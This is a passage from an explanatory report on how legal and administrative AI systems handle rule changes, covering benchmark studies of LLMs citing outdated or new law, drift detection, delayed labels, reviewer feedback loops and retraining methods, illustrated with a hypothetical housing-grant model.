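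That confidence was typical of the wrong answers in the audit. All 19 of Meta AI's had a confidence score of at least 9, as did nine of Perplexity's 14 and four of ChatGPT's seven. The prompt may have encouraged this by telling each system to answer as a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict. Still, a clerk could not have used these scores to pick out the outdated answers.

### China's Civil Code: errors in the other direction

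A Chinese study found the opposite error. On 1 January 2021, China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes, including the Contract Law and the Property Law. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. Courts applied the old statutes in half of them, usually because the events happened before 2021, and the Code in the other half. All the judgments date from after the change, so the comparison separates the effect of the governing law from that of the year of decision.

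Nine language models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to name the governing provisions in the right version. The score is the number of correct provisions as a share of all those that either the model or the court named. Every model scored above 70% in cases under the new Code and below 25% in cases under the old statutes. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the errors were citations of the Code where the old law applied. The opposite error never exceeded 14%.

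Missing knowledge does not seem to be the main problem. When Huang and colleagues showed the models a provision and asked which of two statutes it came from, the models answered correctly 88% to 100% of the time. They also got more than 80% right on 16 questions about when the Code applies to earlier events. More reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 2% without reasoning to 24% at a high setting, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 1% and 3% at every setting.

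The models improved more with a short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the law applied retroactively. The reminder didn't specify which version to choose. GPT-5.4 then reached 42% at the high setting, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from below 15% to about 50%, but Claude Opus 4.6 improved to only about 10%. The models could apparently do more than they did by default, though even the better scores left about half of the old-law provisions wrong or missing.

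The gap of at least 45 points between old-law and new-law cases measures how accurately models choose provisions, not whether they get the outcome of the case right. The Civil Code kept much of the earlier law, so a model that cites the wrong version may still reach the right result.

The Indian and Chinese findings are compatible. India changed part of an existing act that courts had written about for decades, while China replaced whole statutes with a single, much-discussed code. This difference might push models towards the old law in India and the new law in China, but nobody has tested this explanation. The Indian audit also had no group of cases under the old act, so it could not have shown a general preference for new law.

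### Remembering which version was in force

A model choosing between versions of a law from memory must know when each one applied. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on nine kinds of question about time in Chinese law. Three kinds concern statutes: when a version took effect, which version was in force on a given date, and whether a particular version was in force then. Four concern the timeline of a case, such as the order of events or the days between them. The last two concern whether a legal right has expired and whether a plaintiff has sued in time.

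The table gives three of the scores, first without and then with step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 always reasons before it answers, so it has only one score.

| Model | All nine tasks | Name the version in force | Check whether a version was in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 76.7 → 84.6 | 59.5 → 60.6 | 64.2 → 92.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5 → 82.8 | 60.0 → 58.6 | 66.9 → 90.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.1 → 79.9 | 45.6 → 57.7 | 60.8 → 90.8 |
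| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 47.6 | 92.9 |
| LegalOne-8B | 35.3 → 73.0 | 24.6 → 47.1 | 54.8 → 86.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.5 → 69.8 | 40.0 → 37.4 | 49.2 → 78.9 |
| DISC-LawLLM-7B | 41.1 → 38.2 | 10.6 → 14.2 | 50.2 → 45.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 28.1 → 31.6 | 12.8 → 4.2 | 53.5 → 45.2 |

The best models were nearly perfect at putting events in order, with GPT-5.4 correct 98% of the time. But no model scored above 61% when asked to name the version of a statute in force on a given date. Reasoning helped greatly when the question already named a version and the model only had to answer yes or no, but it helped the leading models little when they had to recall the version themselves.

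The 61% looks worse than it is because the marking was strict. In 85% of the errors, on average, the models named the right statute but got the version label wrong or left it out. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 left out the label in 60% of such errors. With reasoning, it left out fewer labels but invented more (19%, up from 8%). A lawyer might understand an answer without the label, but a program that uses the label to look up the statute might fetch the wrong text.

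Questions about deadlines are closer to an institution's daily work, because a model must apply a time limit to the facts of a case. Gemini-3-Flash scored highest both at judging whether a right had expired (77%) and at judging whether the plaintiff had sued in time (83%). Reasoning lowered both scores to 74%. The tests are small, with 180 and 109 cases respectively.

### Changing only the text of the law

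A researcher can isolate the effect of one rule change by keeping the facts fixed and altering only the law. Few real amendments are suitable for this. The Korean benchmark *CALRK-Bench* (2026) contains 48 questions about changed precedents, 44 about provisions that the constitutional court struck down, and only eight about statutory amendments. It leaves out disputed and minor changes, and according to the paper, clear-cut ones are rare.

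For *LawShift*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) created their own changes to legal provisions, of 31 types. Some widen or narrow what a provision covers, some add or remove a condition, and some alter the punishment. The researchers then checked whether a model's prediction changed when it should and stayed the same when it should. Models were reliable in cases where the outcome should not change but struggled where it should. Language models adapted better than other types of models only when the revision changed the punishment. All models did worse when the researchers rephrased a change than when they stated it explicitly, which suggests that the models relied partly on keywords.

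Akarajaradwong and colleagues ran a similar experiment with real Thai amendments. They gave 13 open-weight models the facts of a decided case and the sections the court had cited, once as they stood on the day of the decision and once as they stand today. Three language models graded the answers on the Thai bar examination's scale of 0 to 10, on which a wrong verdict earns at most 4 points.

Today's text lowered the average score by 0.45 points where an amendment had changed the rule at issue, but made no difference where only the wording had changed. The length of an edit did not reliably show whether it had changed the rule. In a 1996 bankruptcy case, the answer depended on a single cross-reference. The old text protected honest buyers against two grounds for undoing a sale, and the amended text protects them against only one. The court had undone the sale on the other ground, so the answer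 would be different today. Repealed provisions lowered the score more, by 0.79 points, because today's statute book contained no replacement for them.

The models rarely changed their verdict when given today's text instead of the right one. For cases that cited amended sections, they agreed with the court 59.2% of the time when given the right text and 57.6% when given today's. For repealed law, the figures were 58.4% and 53.9%. Most of the lost points came from worse reasoning behind the same verdict, so a department that tracked only outcomes would miss most of the decline. This matters because a claimant who wants to appeal needs reasons that cite the right law.

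Stronger models lost more than weaker ones. Muse Glimmer 30B, the best of the 13, lost 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law, while the weakest, OpenThaiGPT 8B, lost 0.09 and 0.48. The researchers think that strong models base their answers more closely on the text they receive, and they expect the loss from a wrong version of a law to grow as models improve.

The newest models perform much better on legal cases. On 13 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led Akarajaradwong and colleagues' ranking of 33 models with 7.78 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 7.68 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 7.28. All of them could search the law in force on the date of each case. Without searching, Claude Fable 5.1 still scored 7.40. But the researchers did not repeat the swap of old and new texts with these models, so it is unknown how much the wrong version of a law would lower the current leaders' scores.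 One indirect clue is that narcotics law is among the three subjects on which the 33 models score lowest on average, and in 69 of the 74 narcotics cases in the full benchmark the court had applied law that is no longer in force.

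## How quickly can a system catch up with a new rule?

The outdated housing model wrongly approves about 170 households a month, so the harm it does depends largely on how long it stays in use. Three delays make up that time:

- noticing, until the people who maintain the model know that the rule has changed
- obtaining correct decisions, until they have enough cases decided under the new rule to train and test a model
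- changing and releasing, until the corrected model is in use

Suppose the model's owners learn of the new rule after two months, spend three months collecting new decisions, and take another month to release the updated model. By then, the agency will have approved about 1,000 households by mistake.

When a rule change is announced in advance, there should be no delay in noticing it. The German tenancy amendment appeared in the official gazette about nine weeks before it took effect, which left time to prepare a corrected system for the first day. But someone has to tell the people who maintain the model. The housing agency's legal department might rewrite the caseworkers' manual without thinking of the model, especially if an outside supplier maintains it. The supplier would then learn of the new limit only from a rise in errors, which it cannot see until correct decisions under the new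 limit come in.

The time needed to obtain those decisions depends on the rule. Anyone can apply a limit of 1,700 to an old application, so the agency could relabel its archive in a day. Some systems need no new decisions because they read the written rule with each case. But if the new rule calls for judgement, people may have to decide real cases before anyone knows which outcomes are correct.

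Releasing a new model as soon as it is ready also has risks. In *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021) warn that a model trained on only a few recent cases may be unstable, and that automatic retraining makes discrimination harder to prevent. They suggest that a system could build the replacement automatically but release it only after a person approves it. At the housing agency, a month of review would lead to another 170 wrong approvals unless staff stopped using the old model in the meantime.

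### Why new decisions take years to outweigh the archive

Suppose caseworkers apply the new limit correctly from 1 July, and the agency regularly retrains its model on every decision it holds. By the end of September, the agency has 5,000 new decisions. About 500 concern households with incomes between 1,700 and 2,000, all of them refusals. The archive holds 10,000 approvals in the same income band. Because the approvals far outnumber the refusals, the retrained model keeps approving these households.

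| Time since the change | Old approvals in the band | New refusals in the band | Approvals as a share of all decisions in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |
| 1 year | 10,000 | 2,000 | 83% |
| 2 years | 10,000 | 4,000 | 71% |
| 5 years | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |

The refusals take five years to match the old approvals in number. By then the model will have given the wrong output for 10,000 households. Retraining every night instead of every quarter would not help, because the old approvals would outnumber the refusals each time. If the agency kept only its latest 100,000 decisions, the wait would fall to two and a half years.

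The wait depends on the size of the archive relative to the yearly intake, here 100,000 to 20,000. The width of the income band makes no difference, because a narrower band would contain fewer old approvals but also fewer new refusals. If half of the affected households stop applying, the wait grows to ten years, because the agency collects only 1,000 refusals a year in the band.

### Does a larger change take longer to learn?

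Some learning programs behave differently from the housing model. Webb and colleagues compared 13 programs that update themselves as cases arrive. They simulated 100 streams of 300,000 cases. Each case had five features with three possible values each, giving 243 combinations, and each combination had one correct outcome out of three. After 100,000 cases, they changed the correct outcome for a chosen share of the combinations without changing the mix of cases.

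Plotting a program's error rate over time gives a recovery curve. The error jumps when the rule changes and then falls as the program sees new cases. A larger change caused a higher jump in every program, but the time to recover followed three patterns:

- Naive Bayes, a simple method that counts how often each feature goes with each outcome, took longer to recover from larger changes. So did one method that combines several models.
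- Four methods built on decision trees took the same time whatever the size of the change.
- For the other seven, recovery time did not rise steadily with the size of the change. One program with a built-in error alarm recovered much faster when every combination changed than when half or three quarters did.

Webb and colleagues do not try to explain the differences. Perhaps a complete change sets off the alarm at once and makes the program start over, while a partial change leaves it working with a mix of old and new patterns. If so, a narrow amendment could take longer to learn than a complete rewrite of the rules. The researchers call their results preliminary, and the results all come from one kind of artificial data that favours decision trees.

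### When correct decisions arrive late

Simulations of this kind normally supply the correct decision, which researchers call the label, right after each prediction, but institutions often have to wait for it. Prati and de Faria (2026) point out in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* that a bank may need weeks to confirm that a payment was fraudulent. Some labels never arrive. For example, a lender that turns down an applicant doesn't find out whether that person would have repaid.

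Benefit agencies face a similar gap. A household that the housing agency wrongly refuses may appeal and get a correct decision, but one that wrongly receives a grant has no reason to complain. After the limit falls to 1,700, all the model's errors are wrongful approvals, so appeals will reveal almost none of them. If the limit had gone up, the errors would have been wrongful refusals, and appeals would have been a useful warning.

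Gomes and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases with abrupt changes after 25,000, 50,000 and 75,000, and ran a group of ten models that resets its members when it detects a rise in errors. With immediate labels, most detections came right after each change. When labels arrived 10,000 cases late, the detections came about 10,000 cases later. Accuracy also stayed below 50% for longer. Guessing would get 50%, because the task had two equally common outcomes. With this delay, the models had to handle at least 10,000 of the 25,000 cases between changes before receiving any label from the current rule. The housing agency would take six months to decide 10,000 cases.

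Awad and Sengar (2026) test a partial remedy in *When Does Oversampling Help?* They ran 15 programs on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, each with one change in the middle, and delayed the labels by 2,500, 10,000 or 20,000 cases. Their score, from 0 to 1, falls sharply if a program does badly on either of the two outcomes. In all six streams, scores fell as the delay grew. Whether the change was abrupt or gradual made no clear difference.

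The programs then predicted the waiting cases again after every 100 new labels, using the updated model. This recovered most of the loss. At the longest delay, it raised the scores of the programs designed for rare outcomes by 0.10 to 0.14. On six real datasets, rechecking helped where the patterns were changing but not where they were stable. An agency could do the same by running its undecided applications through the updated model, though this wouldn't help people who have already received a decision letter.

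Awad and Sengar also examined oversampling, in which a program creates or repeats examples of the rarer outcome so that it counts for more in training. While labels are late, the program builds these extra examples from outdated cases, which could reinforce the old rule instead of giving more weight to a few hundred new refusals. In the simulations, oversampling increased the benefit of rechecking in only six of 27 comparisons.

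All these delays are artificial, even in the real datasets, and the researchers counted them in cases instead of days. None of these experiments timed a working court, agency, insurer or platform from a rule change to its first correct output. An institution could measure this by recording when the rule took effect, when the model's owners heard of it, when they released the correction and when the last stale decision was made.

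### How low can errors go if the rule keeps changing?

Some institutions never catch up completely, because the next change arrives before they have absorbed the last one. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) summarises and extends the theory of this situation. In the simplest version, the rule changes a little after every case. Let Δ be the probability that one such change alters the correct decision for a randomly chosen case. Let d, a measure of the models' flexibility, be the largest number of cases that they could sort into two outcomes in every possible way. For models that can only set an upper income limit, d is 1.

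The lowest error that a learning method can guarantee is then roughly proportional to √(d × Δ), so this error doubles if the rule changes four times as fast. For some common types of model, including those that separate two outcomes with a straight line, no method that learns from past cases can do much better in the worst case, however much computing power it has.

The limit comes from a trade-off over how far back to look. Old cases may follow an outdated rule, but a model that uses only the newest ones has too little to learn from. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, a model trained on the latest m cases has an error of about

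m × Δ / 2 + d / m

Suppose small amendments spread over the year change the correct decision for 10% of the housing agency's cases. The agency makes 20,000 decisions a year, so Δ is 0.000005. If d is 10, training on the latest 2,000 cases, about five weeks' work, gives the lowest error, about 1%. Training on the latest 20,000 cases, or on only the latest 200, gives an error of about 5%. The omitted constants could change these percentages considerably, so the only result that applies to a real agency is the pattern that using too many or too few cases increases the error.

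In practice, nobody knows Δ in advance, so Hanneke and colleagues designed a method that chooses m from the data. Roughly, it uses the longest run of recent cases that a single model can fit with few mistakes.

The theory also covers sudden changes in the rule. If a model uses only cases from after the change, its error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of new cases, regardless of the size of the change. But all these limits apply to systems that learn the rule from decided cases. The theory doesn't account for what an agency can learn by reading the new statute.

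### What drift detectors miss

If nobody tells the model's owners about a new rule, they depend on drift detectors, programs that raise an alarm when a model seems out of date. According to *STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021), most of these track the model's error rate, so they need correct labels. In the housing example, the error rate jumps from zero to 10% on 1 July. A detector that received correct labels promptly would detect that jump quickly.

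Error rates can also rise when no rule has changed. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 5% of the cases it should approve and wrongly approves 20% of the cases it should refuse. If the cases it should refuse grow from a fifth to half of the total, its overall error rate rises from 8% to 12.5%, although it treats each kind of case as before. Prati and de Faria avoid such false alarms by tracking accuracy separately for each outcome. Their method would still raise an alarm for the housing model, because if half of all applicants should now be refused, the model's accuracy on those cases drops from 100% to 80%.

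Their method also estimates current accuracy while labels are missing, using the model's own probabilities for each outcome. This works only if those probabilities are realistic. An outdated model might assign a 99% probability that a household earning 1,850 should get a grant, and the estimate would count that approval as almost certainly right. Even in general tests without this problem, the correction for late labels was only partly successful.

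Cerqueira and colleagues tried to detect changes without labels. They trained a second model to imitate the first and raised an alarm when the two began to disagree more often. Like a monitor that tracks applicants' incomes, this method uses only the facts of each case, so it misses a rule change that leaves the mix of cases the same. Gomes and colleagues list such a change as "important & unobservable".

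In tests on 19 data streams, the imitation method did better than a never-updated model on eight, tied with it on nine and did worse on two. One of the ties was on a stream of bicycle rentals, where both scored 0.02 and a detector with access to every correct label scored 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Late labels were much better than none. Cerqueira and colleagues ranked ten methods on each stream, with 1 as the best. The error-based detector had an average rank of 4.3 with immediate labels and 4.5 with labels that arrived either 250 or 500 cases late. The imitation method, which detects change without labels, averaged 7.0.

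### The feedback trap

An error-based detector compares the model's output with the decision that staff recorded. If staff see the model's suggestion before deciding, their decision is no longer independent of it. For example, a caseworker might accept a suggestion based on the old rule and approve a household earning 1,850, which the new rule would deny. The database then lists "grant" as the correct decision, so the detector finds no error, and the next training set includes an example of the old rule dated after the change. Meta faces the same risk, since it uses every reviewer decision to train its technology.

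If caseworkers accept 90% of the stale suggestions, the model's recorded error rate is 1%, while its real error rate is still 10%. The trap also lengthens the five-year wait. Let a be the share of stale suggestions that staff accept. New refusals then match all the approvals in the band after 5 / (1 − 2a) years:

| Stale suggestions that staff accept | Years until refusals equal approvals |
|---|---|
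| None | 5 |
| 25% | 10 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 50% or more | Never |

Above 50%, even throwing away the whole archive would not help, because most of the new decisions in the band would be wrong too.

Experiments show that people move towards a model's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators labelled transcripts with and without suggestions from a language model. Their agreement with the model averaged 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found a similar shift among 410 crowd workers, who were no faster with suggestions but felt more confident. The researchers then scored the model against the labels it had influenced. For some categories, its F1 score was as much as 0.56 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) than against labels from people who had worked without it. A drift detector that relies on such influenced labels would overestimate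 the model's accuracy.

The design of the software may also matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A case system would add that kind of effort if it accepted a suggestion with one click but required written reasons for overriding it.

Other evidence is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found people relying too much on automated advice and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. Even non-experts can resist bad advice. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of the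 suggestions they received.

None of these experiments changed the rule partway through. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), a study of models that learn from their own outputs, also leaves changes in human labelling to future work. How often staff accept outdated suggestions probably depends on the rule. Caseworkers who have just heard about the new limit would probably notice an income of 1,850. They could more easily miss an amendment like the one in the Thai bankruptcy case, which depended on a single cross-reference.

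The experiments with annotators could measure the model's influence because some people worked without suggestions. An agency that shows a suggestion with every case can't make that comparison. If the housing agency hid the suggestions for a random 5% of applications, it would get about eight independent decisions a month from the affected income band, and the outdated model's suggestions would differ from every correct decision among them.

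## How should a model be retrained on decisions made under two rules?

If the housing agency retrained its model at the end of September on all the decisions it has on record, the 100,000 made before July would outweigh the 5,000 made since, and the model would keep the old income limit of 2,000 instead of learning the new one of 1,700. The agency has to change either the training data or how the model learns from them.

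The table shows what several methods would do for two households with an income of 1,850. One applies in October and should be refused. The other is appealing against a refusal from June, when the limit was still 2,000, and should get its grant.

| Training method | October application | Appeal from June |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions as they stand | Grant (wrong) | Grant |
| Only decisions since 1 July | Refuse | Refuse (wrong) |
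| All decisions, with new ones counting more than 20 times as much | Refuse | Refuse (wrong) |
| Affected cases relabelled | Refuse | Refuse (wrong) |
| Original and relabelled cases together, with the governing date as an input | Refuse | Grant |
| A separate adapter for each rule, chosen by the governing date | Refuse | Grant |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers add to a model while leaving its other weights fixed.

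### Discarding old decisions or counting them less

Training only on decisions since 1 July is simple, and it works for an income limit, because 5,000 cases are plenty to locate one number. But the agency would also throw away the 90,000 old decisions, 90% of the archive, that are still correct. This loss would matter most for rare provisions. Suppose a special rule for foster families applies to one applicant in a thousand. The archive holds about 100 examples, and the first three months of new decisions add about five. A model trained only on the new decisions could easily make wrong decisions about foster families, although their rule never changed. On 1 July itself, the agency would have no new decisions to train on.

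Recency weighting keeps the old cases but makes them count less. In a common scheme, a decision's weight halves after every fixed period, called the half-life. If the housing archive covers the last five years, the new refusals overtake the old approvals after about one half-life. With a half-life of six months, that happens around the end of December, and all the decisions together carry as much weight as 14,400 fresh ones. With a half-life of one month, the model switches by early August, but its training data then carry as much weight as only 2,400 fresh decisions. The weights depend only on age, so the foster family examples lose influence as fast as the outdated approvals.

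### When more history hurts

In *When the Past Misleads*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how far back training data should go. They simulated 50 periods with 5,000 cases each, trained a simple statistical model on windows that reached progressively further back, and always tested it on the latest period. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

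When nothing changed over time, more history helped slightly at first and then made no difference. When only the mix of cases changed, AUC stayed flat. When the correct answers gradually changed, AUC held steady at first as the window grew, then fell. But the income limit changes in one step, so for the affected households a decision from June is as outdated as one from five years ago.

The researchers then used records of 1.3 million students at 23 community colleges in a southern US state to predict whether first-year students would return the next autumn. Older data helped a little at some colleges, made no difference at others, and at a third group first raised AUC and then lowered it. Concept shift had no significant link with AUC across all the models, and a link appeared only among the third of the models with the most training data. No written rule had changed in these data, since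 the students decided for themselves whether to return. The study also offers no way to find the point at which older data start to do harm.

Training on more history can also widen the gap in AUC between groups. In one simulation, the correct answers changed for one group but not for another. As the training window grew, AUC fell for the first group and rose for the second, because the shared model moved towards the unchanged pattern. In the college data, groups that differed more in concept shift also differed more in AUC, although no group did worse everywhere.

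The same could happen at the housing agency if the new limit applied only to people living alone. Each additional year of old decisions would teach the model more about families but reinforce the old limit for people living alone. If the agency chose its training window by overall accuracy, it could miss the errors for that second group.

### Relabelling the affected cases

Relabelling means recording, for each old case, the decision the new rule would give. For the housing agency, this takes one database query, which finds the approvals with incomes between the two limits and changes them to refusals. A model retrained on the relabelled cases can apply the new limit from the first day, and it still learns from the 90,000 decisions the new rule doesn't change.

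Relabeling old cases under the new rule works only if their files contain the facts that rule depends on. If the new rule also capped savings, and the old form had no question about savings, nobody could relabel those cases from their files.

The direction of the change matters too. Lowering the limit turns approvals into refusals, because a single failed condition is enough for a refusal. Raising it to 2,300 would turn refusals into approvals, but only for applicants who also met every other condition. A caseworker who saw an income of 2,100 under the old limit may have refused without checking the other conditions.

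Affected cases are harder to find when the rules are less mechanical. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a content moderation system that uses a library of past cases. After a policy change, a search by keyword and similarity of meaning finds cases the change might affect. Moderators then correct the labels and recorded reasons where necessary. Good labels take a lot of work to produce. To build the first version of the library, 20 senior moderators labelled cases in five rounds. Reviewers rechecked a random 10% of the labels each time and passed a batch only if agreement exceeded 95%.

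The search does not have to be perfect. If it finds 9,000 of the 10,000 outdated housing approvals, the corrected refusals outnumber the remaining approvals nine to one. The missed cases are more dangerous if they have something in common. For example, if a keyword search overlooks applications written in Spanish, the model may keep applying the old limit to Spanish speakers.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) calls relabelling old moderation data "often impractical", but software can reduce the work. For *CoPE* (2025), a small language model for labelling content, software labelled the same material under successive versions of a policy, and people then checked the items whose labels differed. This was still slow, but it avoided relabelling everything by hand after each major revision. The check would miss any item that the software mislabelled in the same way under both versions.

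*ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the judgement to models. Its system screens advertisements at the Chinese technology company Tencent, where new policies ban ads that reviewers used to allow, such as those that exploit parents' anxiety about school results. The system first trains on a few ads labelled under the new policy, together with some old ones. For other old ads, one model generates a case that the ad breaks the new policy, a second generates a case that it doesn't, and a third decides after looking up the policy text. For example, the third model classified an ad promising six years of school maths in 15 days as a violation.

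Ji and colleagues report better results than with ordinary fine-tuning. But they tested only policies that add bans, not policies that permit what a platform used to remove. If the deciding model misapplies the new policy, it can repeat the same mistake throughout the archive.

Sometimes people have to decide new cases before a model can learn the new rule, and they have time for only a few. Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, compared ways to choose these cases on two years of network traffic from 21 types of household device. Retraining on a random sample worked better than retraining on cases picked by a drift detector, because the detector's choices covered only part of what had changed. But a housing agency should not sample from all its applications, because only about 100 in every 1,000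 fall between the two limits and are affected by the change. It could sample randomly from those instead.

### Repairing only the affected group

Retraining a whole model can damage parts of it that worked. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied a small neural network that uses census data to predict whether a person has public health insurance. They trained it on data from 3,166 people in Nebraska and applied it to 12,000 people in Louisiana, where its accuracy was 13.7% lower.

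The shift in this study is between two US states, not over time, and the model predicts whether people are covered, not what an insurer decides. The repair problem is still similar, because the link between facts and outcome differs more for some people than for others. The researchers' method, SHIFT, searches for groups whose accuracy has dropped sharply and for the variables that might explain the drop. It found that accuracy had fallen by 19.4% for a group containing half of the Louisiana sample, and it identified demographic variables as a possible explanation.

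The researchers then compared a general repair with a targeted one. The general repair retrained the model for everyone on all 34 variables, while the targeted repair changed it only for that group and only with respect to the demographic variables. The scores are AUC on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Everyone | Group with a large loss under the original model | Group with a large loss under general retraining |
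|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 | 59.0 | – |
| General retraining | 73.0 | 67.3 | 41.8 |
| Targeted update | 74.8 | 67.7 | 66.4 |

The overall difference of 1.8 points is uncertain because the ranges of plausible values overlap (71.0 to 75.0 and 72.8 to 76.8). The gap in the last column is large, but the researchers chose that group because general retraining did badly there, so the comparison favours the targeted update. The ranges for that group also overlap (24.6 to 59.2 and 46.8 to 83.6).

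A housing agency could make a targeted repair without a statistical search, because the statute defines the affected group. It could keep the old model for incomes below 1,700 and for incomes of 2,000 or more, and replace it only in between. The combined model becomes harder to maintain as amendments accumulate, because later repairs may overlap with earlier ones.

### Adding the governing date as an input

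To handle both the October application and the June appeal, a model needs an input that shows which rule governs each case. The agency can add the governing date to the inputs and put every old case into the training data twice, once with a date before July and the original decision, and once with a date after the change and the decision under the new rule. For a household earning 1,850, the first copy shows a grant and the second a refusal. This doubles the training set to 200,000 cases, and the model can be ready on 1 July.

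The relabelled copies are essential at the start. Without them, every training case dates from before July, and the model cannot learn that a later date makes a difference.

Some simple models can only separate grants from refusals with a straight line. Given income and date as plain numbers, such a model would learn a limit that falls gradually from 2,000 to 1,700, and it would make errors both before and after 1 July. Replacing the date with a label for the version of the rule avoids this.

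The method also fails if someone enters the wrong date. One date per case may not be enough either. In the German blood test cases, the officer's order and the use of the result in court fell under different versions of the law.

### Training in date order

An agency can also keep training the existing model on new decisions as they arrive. The model then learns from the newest cases last, so the housing model would switch to the new limit sooner than if the agency shuffled old and new cases together. But the model may forget what it learned about foster families. Replay, which mixes stored older cases into the new training data, is meant to prevent that.

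*ChronosLex* (T.Y.S.S, Vuong and Grabmair, 2024) made the first systematic comparison of such methods for legal classifiers. It used six datasets from three sources. Four of the tasks assign topics to UK or EU legislation. The other two are based on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. One predicts which articles of the European Convention the applicant invoked, and the other predicts which articles the court found the state had violated. Only the last task predicts a decision.

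The researchers first split each training set into an older and a newer half. They then trained on the full set, either shuffled or in date order, and tried several additions to the date-order training. The table gives macro-F1 on the most recent documents. Its last row shows one of three methods that look for patterns that are stable over time.

| Training | UK, 18 topics | UK, 69 topics | EU, 21 topics | EU, 127 topics | Violations found | Violations alleged |
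|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older half | 72.9 | 50.5 | 59.2 | 38.4 | 47.7 | 43.8 |
| Recent half | 73.3 | 52.4 | 64.1 | 43.7 | 52.3 | 49.1 |
| Everything, shuffled | 75.0 | 54.9 | 67.7 | 44.2 | 53.3 | 51.9 |
| Everything, in date order | 78.7 | 55.2 | 66.3 | 45.0 | 52.4 | 50.8 |
| Date order with replay | 80.3 | 55.9 | 68.3 | 45.4 | 55.9 | 49.3 |
| Date order with adapters | 80.6 | 56.3 | 68.0 | 46.2 | 52.8 | 50.6 |
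| Stable patterns (IRM) | 77.8 | 52.1 | 62.5 | 40.7 | 51.6 | 50.0 |

Training on the recent half of the data gave higher scores than training on the older half on every dataset, by 0.3 to 5.3 points. Adding the older half back raised every score by a further 0.5 to 3.6 points. In the simulation by Yao and colleagues, however, older data soon stopped helping. The results probably differ because a task with 69 or 127 topics has many rare ones, for which even older examples help.

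Training in date order beat shuffling on only three of the six datasets. T.Y.S.S and colleagues attribute the losses on the other three to overfitting to recent documents. Adding replay raised scores above those from shuffling on two of those three, and adding adapters did so on one. Neither helped on the alleged violations dataset. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation in the results, whose standard deviation reached about ten points on the 69-topic task.

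A single test period can also be unusual, so the researchers repeated the comparison across periods, each time training on data up to one period and testing on the next. Date order alone beat shuffling on only two of the six datasets, while replay and adapters each beat it on all six, by 0.2 to 4.0 points. Date order alone also had no clear advantage on new cases in Ovcharov's Ukrainian data.

These gains do not measure how well a model learns a new rule, because much of the change in the datasets is in vocabulary and the researchers could not separate sudden changes from gradual ones. They tested only on later documents because they saw limited practical need for accuracy on older ones, but a panel that hears appeals under the old income limit needs that accuracy.

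### Why stable patterns are the wrong aim

The three methods that look for stable patterns treat each stretch of years as a separate group and favour patterns that hold in every group. In the moving test, all three had a lower macro-F1 than ordinary shuffled training on every dataset. But on violations found, all three beat shuffled training on the study's two other measures. One of these is micro-F1, in which common outcomes count most, and the method in the table raised it from 69.3 to 76.3. Its macro-F1 fell from 51.4 to 48.7, which suggests that it did better on common articles and worse on rare ones.

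The housing grant shows why such methods fail when a rule moves. One of the three, GroupDRO, tries to make the model's loss in its worst period as small as possible. The loss is a penalty for giving the correct decision a low probability. Let p be the probability of a grant that the model gives to a household earning 1,850, and suppose it gets all unaffected cases right. The losses for that household are

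old period: −log p

new period: −log(1 − p)

Raising p reduces the first loss and increases the second. The larger of the two is smallest when p = 0.5. So if the agency trains on both periods without labeling which rule applies to each decision, this method assigns a probability of 0.5 to exactly the households whose correct decision has changed.

Seeking stability makes sense when the rule stays the same but irrelevant details change, such as the layout of the application form. After a rule change, the model has to learn the difference between the periods.

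### How replay brings back the old rule

Replay keeps foster families in the training data, but after the rule change, one in ten randomly chosen old housing decisions is an outdated approval. If half of the cases in each round of training are old, the data contains as many approvals as refusals between the two limits. With a smaller share of old cases, refusals outnumber approvals, but the model still trains on contradictory examples. The agency can avoid this by relabelling the affected cases or leaving them out of the replay.

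In *LexTempus*, T.Y.S.S and Vuong (2025) trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They then asked for reasoning in *L. v. Lithuania*, a case about the legal recognition of a transgender person's gender. The version trained with replay relied on *Cossey v. UK* (1990), which left the matter largely to each state. The researchers' own model cited *Christine Goodwin v. UK* (2002), in which the court abandoned that position.

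This is a single example that the researchers selected. On 750 judgments published after the training data ended, the replay version wrote paragraphs closer to the court's own and scored higher for factual consistency, 69.5 against 65.3. Replay may therefore improve a model's writing in general but still revive an overruled precedent.

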